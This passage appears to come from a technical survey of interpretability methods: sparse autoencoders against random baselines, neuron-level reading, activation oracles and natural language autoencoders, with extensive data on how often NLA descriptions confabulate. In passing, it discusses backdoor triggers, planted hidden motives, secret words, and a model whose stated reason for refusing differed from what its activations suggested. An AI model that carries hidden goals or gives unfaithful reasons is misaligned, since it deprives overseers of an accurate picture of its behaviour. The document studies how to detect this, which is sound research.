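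When a feature is measured by projecting the activation onto its direction, the 19 or so other active features add an error of about √(19/100) ≈ 0.44 times a typical feature's strength. For 160 random features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the error is 0.26. Recovery is still possible despite this interference. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 out of 3,200, yet its FVE was about 0.67. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right variables. The missing rare features are a direct problem for discovery, because an unnoticed variable may well be rare.

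Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature has a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
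- In the frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random pattern. Training can adjust only its threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

If the usual tests really detect meaningful features, an ordinary SAE should beat all three easily. The probing test finds the single feature that best identifies a concept and measures its accuracy, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing test tries to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

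| | FVE | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline on each test. That baseline scored 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary SAE, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72 for the SAE. No single baseline did that well on both. In a third test, which measured interpretability, one language model described a feature and another used the description to predict which texts activate it. The predictions were 87% accurate for the best baseline and 90% accurate for the ordinary SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%.

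The strongest baseline, which uses soft-frozen directions, is also only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, which leaves a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 that training can change (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that soft-frozen directions have almost no chance of reaching 0.8 with any particular true feature, but partial alignment may be enough for these tests. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still leaves a free component of up to 0.31, and the editing score then fell only to 0.68.

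Both decoder baselines also have a fully trained encoder, and the probing and interpretability tests depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-encoder baseline randomises this timing and did clearly worse on both tests, though its probing score of 0.64 is still well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

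The editing test also has a weakness. Its score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma and on a Llama model, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a difference between methods would be hard to detect.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. What the results imply for discovery depends on whether researchers want to learn about the data or about the network. A random feature that happens to respond to kind words could still suggest a true hypothesis about which headlines people click on, and researchers could check it against the headlines. But the feature would be poor evidence that the network has a variable for kindness. A readable description and a good probing score can't establish that,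 since features with random parts often have both. The board games offer a sharper test, because SAEs on an untrained Othello network could reconstruct almost none of the board. Running the frozen baselines on the trained network would show how much of the SAEs' high score on that network comes from learned features.

### Reading the network's own neurons

Researchers may not need a learned dictionary at all. They turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed unreadable. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread such cases. Cammarata blames flaws in the design of the early image model InceptionV1 and weak tools for studying it. Later improvements to the design, with the same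 model size and training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the broader argument a working hypothesis.

In a language model, the neurons in question belong to the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. Each neuron i has an activation aᵢ and a fixed direction wᵢ, and together the neurons add

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

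to the residual stream. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, so the network already contains a dictionary of its own, with no reconstruction error and no dependence on the random start of a second training run. Whether people can read it depends on how many neurons matter at once and whether each has a consistent meaning.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Its test model uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those blocks, or 7.8%, raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the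 number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold, leaving a person with much more to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs, and used them to trace how a model produces its outputs.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still have different functions on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly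 the same meaning across most layers.

If these results hold up, an SAE is no longer the obvious way to list candidates, and a researcher can test a suspected neuron by switching off exactly what the network computed. But some variables would still be split across neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. An unfamiliar variable might likewise appear as dozens of partial ones, and an analyst would have to notice that they belong together. Neurons also exclude what attention heads add to the residual stream, because they cover only what the MLPs add.

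The trade-off between known and unknown concepts also applies to neurons. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons chosen without labelled examples to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels, much as SAE features had. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

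Neurons are no easier to label. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when the model retrieves the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it retrieves the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when this neuron is active doesn't include the name "John".

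## Training a language model to describe activations

Labels for neurons and SAE features usually come from the texts that activate them most, and these labels are often wrong. An alternative is to give the activation itself to a language model and have the model describe it. A single sentence can also combine several variables that an SAE would list as separate features.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

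A language model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. Embeddings are as long as the activations in later layers, so a researcher can put an activation from the middle of the network where a token's embedding would normally go. Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, did this without any training. The researcher writes a prompt that contains a placeholder, for example one that asks the model to explain the meaning of "X", replaces "X" with the activation, and reads what the model writes next.

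Language models can describe activations to some extent, but their usual training doesn't prepare them to receive a mid-network activation in place of a word. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that models not trained for this task performed near chance on yes-or-no questions about activations, although they suspect the prompt format was largely responsible.

### Training on questions with known answers

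LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one copy of a model to answer questions about another copy's activations. The other copy holds conversations under an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The copy being trained receives activations from these conversations and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The instruction determines the right answer, so the researchers know it without interpreting the activations.

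Karvonen, who also led the board-game benchmark for SAEs, wanted a model that could answer any question about an activation, which the team called an activation oracle. They trained it on about a million examples from three sources:

- the LatentQA questions about instructions;
- seven existing classification tasks, reworded as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?";
- a prediction task in which the oracle gets the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and must produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them.

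The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Giving this task 60% of a fixed total of 400,000 examples also improved most results.

To insert an activation v, the oracle adds it to the placeholder's own activation h in an early layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, so the same oracle can read activations from different layers, but it discards the original length of v. If a network distinguishes two concepts only by length, as in the nested shells that some SAE designs fail on, a single activation isn't enough for the oracle to tell them apart.

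Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. The oracles' answers sometimes included facts that were not in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. On the open models, its answers about attributes such as the person's favourite food were correct about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training.

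An oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty, so it tends to answer even when it has little information. Its training may also encourage shortcuts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle infers the words near the activation and paraphrases them.

### A list of concepts between activation and answer

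It is hard to check an oracle's answer because nothing shows which part of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the answer pass through a short list of concepts. Their encoder compares the activation a at each position with 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 strongest matches, and converts these back into a vector for the decoder:

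a′ = E × TopK(Wa + b)

W contains the directions, b contains the offsets, and E contains the vectors that represent each concept to the decoder. The decoder is a language model that receives a′ and a question. It doesn't receive the original activation, and the encoder doesn't receive the question, so the encoder has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

This resembles an SAE, but the concepts had to help predict the text that came next rather than reconstruct the activation. Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The model under study read the first 32, the encoder received the model's activations for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model had assumed about its user.

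A researcher can trace the decoder's answer back to the active concepts. When the model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically the user's safety, while the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Concepts associated with liability were active, though Huang and colleagues treat such uses of the decoder as speculative.

For discovery, one could read the concept list without using the decoder, since the list doesn't depend on the question. But the concepts still need labels, which can be hard to interpret. In one example, the question was what gender the model assumed the user to be, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Someone already thinking about gender could make sense of these labels, but they would be a poor hint for anyone else.

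### From activation to text and back

Question-answering methods need examples with known answers, which exist only for properties that researchers can already label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the answers with a round trip. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and training minimises the average of

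L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The team reports reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure that researchers use for SAEs.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe the activation, which replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. If the activation comes from layer l, the reconstructor keeps only the first l layers. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its final activation into the estimate of h. All activations are first scaled to length 1, so an NLA, like an oracle, cannot report anything that the network encodes only in an activation's length.

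Plain copies didn't work because the verbalizer wrote nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the team began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

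After the warm start, no more summaries are needed. Each training step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for each activation in a batch, with some randomness.
2. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression to bring its output for each description closer to the true activation.
3. The verbalizer takes one step of reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely.

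The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses whole words, so its descriptions can't be adjusted in small, continuous steps. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, which compares descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions have errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the first is better than the group's average and becomes more likely, while the last becomes less likely. They used the negative logarithm of the error as the reward, though they don't consider this strictly necessary.

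A penalty keeps the text readable. It equals a constant β times the average of

log [V(z|h) / V₀(z|h)]

where V(z|h) is the probability that the current verbalizer writes z, and V₀(z|h) is the same probability right after the warm start. The average is zero if the verbalizer hasn't changed, and it grows as the verbalizer favours text that its earlier version would rarely have written.

The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. That is more than six times the GPU-hours Karvonen and colleagues needed for an oracle on a much larger model, although they used a different chip. Others have since trained their own NLAs. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports an increase in FVE from 0.53 to about 0.78 in 800 steps.

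The loss does not require a description to be true or even in English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising. A verbalizer could also score well by repeating the input, and finished verbalizers sometimes quote it.

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, using question answering and token prediction for the warm start instead of summaries. The descriptions were specific enough for the reconstructor to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But for a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concludes that training rewards text that puts the reconstructor in a similar state, whether or not it describes the activation.

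Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme, rebuilt activations from both versions of the description, and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

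### What a question gives away

An NLA can help find a variable that no one has thought to ask about, which an oracle cannot do. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to that observation.

They also argue that an unprompted statement is better evidence. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, and an oracle can guess that answer without finding it in the activation.

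This can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a variable is present in 1% of activations, and an oracle asked about it answers yes for 90% of the activations where it is present and 30% of those where it is absent. A yes then raises the probability that the variable is present from 1% to only about 3%. Now suppose an NLA mentions the variable for just 20% of the activations where it is present and 0.5% of those where it is absent. A mention raises the probability to about 29%, even though the NLA misses the variable far more often than the oracle does. If the NLA doesn't mention the variable, the probability falls only slightly, to about 0.8%.

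The advantage is smaller for a reader with no particular variable in mind. The 0.5% is the rate of false mentions for a single variable, but this reader can be misled by a false mention of anything. A few hundred descriptions will contain many false leads, so each lead needs a separate check.

The two tools overlap, since an oracle can also take open-ended prompts. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues asked their oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" But training rewards an oracle for answering the question and an NLA for including whatever helps rebuild the activation. One could also use an NLA to suggest a variable and then question an oracle about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalizers to answer questions, but found that simple rewording could shift the scores by about 10% in either direction.

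### What a description can miss

An NLA reads one layer at one position, so it can miss a variable that appears elsewhere or is spread over several layers, like the belief states that Shai and colleagues could see only by combining layers. The choice of layer affected an audit of a model with a planted motive. NLAs trained on layers near the middle of the model revealed the motive. Those trained on layers two-thirds of the way through the model did not, although their descriptions included some of the behaviours it caused.

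Descriptions also take a lot of compute to produce. At about 500 tokens per activation, covering every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a small length penalty cut descriptions by about 40% with a fairly small loss of FVE.

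Some information may not be expressible in words, which is a more basic problem for discovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it. They don't know how common such cases are. An NLA also can't show the geometry of a representation. Its description might include the fact that a line of text is nearly full, but not the curve that Claude uses to count characters. A variable with no name might appear as a clumsy paraphrase, as a familiar concept that roughly fits, or not at all.

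However, a variable may be expressible in words even if a description omits it. Chalnev's verbalizer, trained on English, was close to chance at identifying a text's language. Adding other languages to the training data raised its accuracy to between 78% and 86%, though linear probes reached 99%.

The warm start also affects what an NLA describes. The prompt used for it told Claude to imagine what a language model "must be thinking about" and suggested types of features, such as grammar, genre and what the next words should be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. So the descriptions are unprompted only in that nobody asks about a particular variable.

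*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested these biases on Qwen2.5-7B by changing Claude's summaries. When every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 iterations, presumably because it took up space without helping reconstruction. But when Claude was told to make every statement false, the NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for normal summaries, and nearly all its claims about the text remained false. The FVE may have stayed high because Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly. A separate NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each normal summary, which is about the end of the text, reached 0.67.

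Verbalizers may also help label dictionary features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin describe trying this on Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability tools. They gave the verbalizer an SAE feature's direction instead of an activation and sometimes got a reasonable label without looking at any example texts. They call the test unscientific and don't know why it works.

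### More layers, more positions and fewer false claims

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to relax several of these limits, using Qwen3-8B. Their basic NLA was trained on layer 24, but for some models with a secret word, its descriptions revealed the word more reliably when it was given an activation from an earlier layer. They therefore gave the verbalizer activations from all 28 layers from 8 to 35. The reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, because adding more layers to its target brought no clear benefit.

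To include earlier positions, they added one more input, a weighted average of the preceding layer-24 activations:

p(t) = sum over s < t of w(s) × Bh(s)

Here h(s) is the activation at position s, and B is a learned matrix. The weights w(s) sum to 1 and are largest where h(s), multiplied by another learned matrix, points in a similar direction to the current activation h(t). This mainly helped the NLA reveal when a piece of prose was written.

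They also tried giving the verbalizer 12 consecutive activations directly. Its descriptions then copied runs of about 11 tokens from the text, compared with about 3 for the basic NLA. A reconstructor trained only on the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for this NLA, so copying alone could account for much of a good score.

Bazzani and Mossing trained a separate NLA that reads the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, so that long transcripts need fewer descriptions. At the maximum width, a 10,000-token transcript needs about 40 descriptions instead of 10,000. Averaging is more likely to lose a variable that the network represents at only a few tokens. Secret words appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply and became harder to detect as the window grew. Signs that the model represented information as invented were present throughout the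 invented passage, so a wider window made them easier to detect until it extended beyond the passage.

Finally, the researchers added a reward for factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and several sampled continuations, then scored its claims from 1 to 9. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mostly by becoming vague. When they used it only for a further 50 iterations at the end, checkable claims became substantially more accurate with little added vagueness. However, the NLA also became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

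Under its instructions, the judge gives no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. Training on this reward therefore doesn't directly improve the claims that matter most for discovering an unknown variable. It might even discourage them, since a description has limited space and checkable claims can earn credit.

Longer training doesn't solve this problem either. Every test score improved during the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace the method with details that are more useful for reconstructing the layer 24 activation. A variable that accounts for only a small part of the activation could disappear from the descriptions in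 the same way, even if it is important to the model's forecast.

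## How accurate the descriptions are

An NLA's description can contain claims about the text, such as that it concerns Korean history, and claims about the model, such as that it plans to end a line with "rabbit". Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, so nearly all measurements of confabulation cover only those claims. Most claims about the text are wrong in the NLAs that anyone can download.

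### Right theme, wrong name

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on web-like text, then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and compare them with the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in this test, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details, such as supposed quotations. The wrong claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

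Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a claim is reliable. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier positions. In another test, they deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

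A reader who trusts only repeated claims can miss correct ones. The secret words in Bazzani and Mossing's models appeared mostly at the start of a reply, so such a reader might have dismissed them.

### Useful descriptions made of false claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model compared each description with the text up to the activation and labelled every claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Reasonable inferences counted as supported. Predictions about the coming text and claims about hidden computation were not counted.

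The text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% and 76.3% for two sizes of Gemma 3, and 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. In an example from a Qwen NLA, the text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave three invented names.

These descriptions were still informative. A second judge, which saw only the description, identified properties of the text such as its topic, sentiment or tense with 79% to 86% accuracy. It also picked the true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

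A harder test used pairs of similar texts with different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without a description, the judge could only guess who had lent the book. A description raised the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.19 to 0.29 nats early in training and 0.31 to 0.49 nats later. Moving from a 50% chance of being right to certainty would be a gain of about 0.69 nats, so the descriptions captured some of these distinctions but missed many.

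### Whether training makes confabulation worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training of the Claude NLAs, even though true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, false claims became more common.

An index of confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index averages the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, so the correlations reflect both. Any two quantities that grow during a training run will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. But Lek and colleagues also plotted the share of unsupported claims separately, and it rose too.

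*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found a steeper decline on Qwen2.5-7B. Its judge rated 21% of claims as true after the warm start and 7.6% at the end of training. For the NLA that had learned from deliberately false summaries, the share rose from 0.08% to 0.7%. The normal NLA's final share of true claims was about eleven times as high, although the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well. Reconstruction quality is also a poor guide to accuracy when comparing NLAs across models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the normal Qwen NLA (0.61 against 0.70) but made far more accurate claims.

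Training also removed mentions of Carthage that were spread throughout Claude's summaries in the same study. After 200 iterations, only 0.6% of the descriptions still mentioned it. But false claims can help reconstruction, and training doesn't discourage those that do.

### What a squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also identified information that the usual reward ignores even with a perfect reconstructor. Many activations could lead the verbalizer to write the same description z. Let H be one of these, chosen at random, and let u be the reconstructor's guess. Both have length 1, so

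‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2(H · u)

Averaging over all the activations compatible with z replaces H with its mean, μ:

average error = 2 − 2(μ · u)

The best guess points in the direction of μ, the average activation compatible with the description, and leaves an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. Two descriptions with the same average therefore get the same best possible score, even if one narrows down the possibilities much more.

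Their example has four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down. Without a description, the average is zero and the error is 2. The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left cancel, so the average is still zero and the error is still 2. With "right or up", the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, and the error falls to 0.59. Both descriptions contain one bit of information, but only the second receives a reward.

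This could hide a variable from someone reading the descriptions. If a network represented "mine" and "yours" as opposite directions, the description "this square is occupied" would be true and useful, but it would leave the reconstructor with two possible directions that cancel out. Real activations contain many features at once and seldom cancel so completely, and nobody has measured how much information NLAs lose this way.

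### Rewarding the whole range of possibilities

Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the true activation along with the description. The reconstructor has to remove the noise, and Flow-NLA rewards descriptions that help with this.

Suppose the true activation in the four-direction example is right, or (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate moves it to (0.55, 0.5). Given only this position, the probability is 51% for right and 44% for up, with the rest split between left and down. The best guess is the probability-weighted average of the four directions, (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. The description "left or right", which didn't improve the guess without the noisy position, now rules out up and down. This raises the probability of right to about 96%, moves the best guess to (0.91, 0), and reduces the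 squared error to 0.01.

The amount of noise matters. With almost none, the reconstructor doesn't need the description, and with nothing but noise, only the average counts again. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of noise levels. It mixes the activation x, after a fixed rescaling, with random noise ε to give ax + bε, where a² + b² = 1. The reward for a description z of activation h is

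R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, E is an average over random noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost none). In the example, the description "left or right" scores about log 2 nats (one bit) higher than an uninformative description, and one bit is all the information it contains.

These are the results on the three models, with percentages for all scores:

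| Model | NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Properties of the text | Choice of continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 92.6 | 79.4 | 98.0 |
| | Retrained | 83.7 | 79.7 | 97.6 |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9 | 80.3 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 83.1 | 84.7 | 96.6 |
| | Retrained | 77.8 | 84.2 | 96.2 |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained | 81.3 | 77.5 | 96.0 |
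| | Flow-NLA | 72.8 | 78.4 | 95.4 |

Flow-NLA made fewer false claims while losing little information, but even its best version got about three in five claims wrong. The improvement came mostly from preventing the increase in confabulation that ordinary training causes, rather than from correcting errors already present after the warm start.

It is less clear why Flow-NLA works. The blind spot explains why some true information goes unrewarded, but not why false claims multiply. Flow-NLA's reward also concerns the activation rather than the text, so Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording. They caution against crediting the whole improvement to the new reward, because the methods compared also differed in other ways.

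### Which claims the score depends on

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a false alternative and measured the effect on reconstruction. Only about 2% of the replacements made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, because the test detected only 28% of cases in a control where the activation was known to encode the topic. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general subject.

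Probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts from the activations as at recovering the general subject. The activations may not contain many of the details in the NLA's descriptions. If so, a verbalizer trained during its warm start to write specific descriptions would have to make those details up.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false wording helped the reconstructor identify the activation. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording. Larger NLAs show less sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French, and these changes reduced FVE only slightly.

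Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study to keep certain facts easy to read from its activations. Those facts must be chosen beforehand, so the remedy can't help with a variable nobody has anticipated.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reconstructor can tell a true description from a slightly false one. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned several candidate descriptions into activations, which were compared with the real activation. The NLA's own description gave a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer match than copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", in only 60.2% of comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

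On average, changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to changes in wording than to changes in the claims.

However, Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true. Lek and colleagues' figure of 92.6% for a released NLA on the same model makes this doubtful. If the original claim was already false, comparing it with another false claim can't show whether the reconstructor favors true claims. The 60.2% may therefore understate its ability to do so, and a fairer test would start from claims already checked against the conversation.

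### Identifying without describing

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that no amount of reconstruction accuracy would show that a description is a correct explanation. They imagine describing a state as one that is active on apologetic words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part of this description identifies the activation, while the second characterises it, because it concerns what the state does in the network. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, one could delete the second, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the reconstruction score.

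Šekrst and Geld accept that a characterisation can affect the reconstruction, but they argue that it is rewarded for bringing the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the characterisation is true. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him but be wrong about what he did.

They also interpret the deletion test differently. They argue that if the score measured truth, deleting related and unrelated false claims should affect it equally. But deleting the related ones affected it more, as one would expect if the reconstructor simply benefits from words close to the right topic. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that describe the model's processing.

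Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means, such as steering with edited descriptions. Šekrst and Geld reply that those means are weakest for hidden goals and deception, the cases for which auditors most want the tool. They propose that NLAs report identifying and characterising claims separately and mark each characterisation as a hypothesis until an experiment on the model supports it. They also propose publishing the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest. Treating that rate as a minimum requires evidence, since nobody knows whether verbalizers are less accurate about processing than about text.

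The objection is strong against reading a description as an account of why a model acted, but weaker when the aim is to discover which property of the world an activation tracks. A researcher who learns that an activation is associated with "written by a Japanese speaker" has a variable to test, even if the description is wrong about how the model uses it. But a description can also identify an activation by its subject matter without mentioning the variable of interest, so researchers still need to measure how often descriptions mention that variable.

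### Compared with reading the text

A true description is of little use if the input text alone would have given the same answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, compared earlier verbalizers, which read activations, with a model that reads only the text. If a task requires privileged information, meaning information that the activations provide and the input text does not, the text-only model should do worse. On some of the tasks used in earlier studies, the activations seemed to add nothing.

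Descriptions can also include facts that come from the verbalizer rather than the activation. If an activation encodes the name Marie Curie, for example, the description might add that she was a physicist even if the model under study never learned this. When the verbalizer starts as a copy of that model, it is hard to tell which of the two sources a fact came from.

The best evidence that NLAs can add something comes from Bazzani and Mossing, who looked for information that Qwen3-8B represents but can't report well. They used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the age group, period or native language. Qwen then guessed that attribute from either the document or NLA descriptions of activations at four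 to eight random positions in it.

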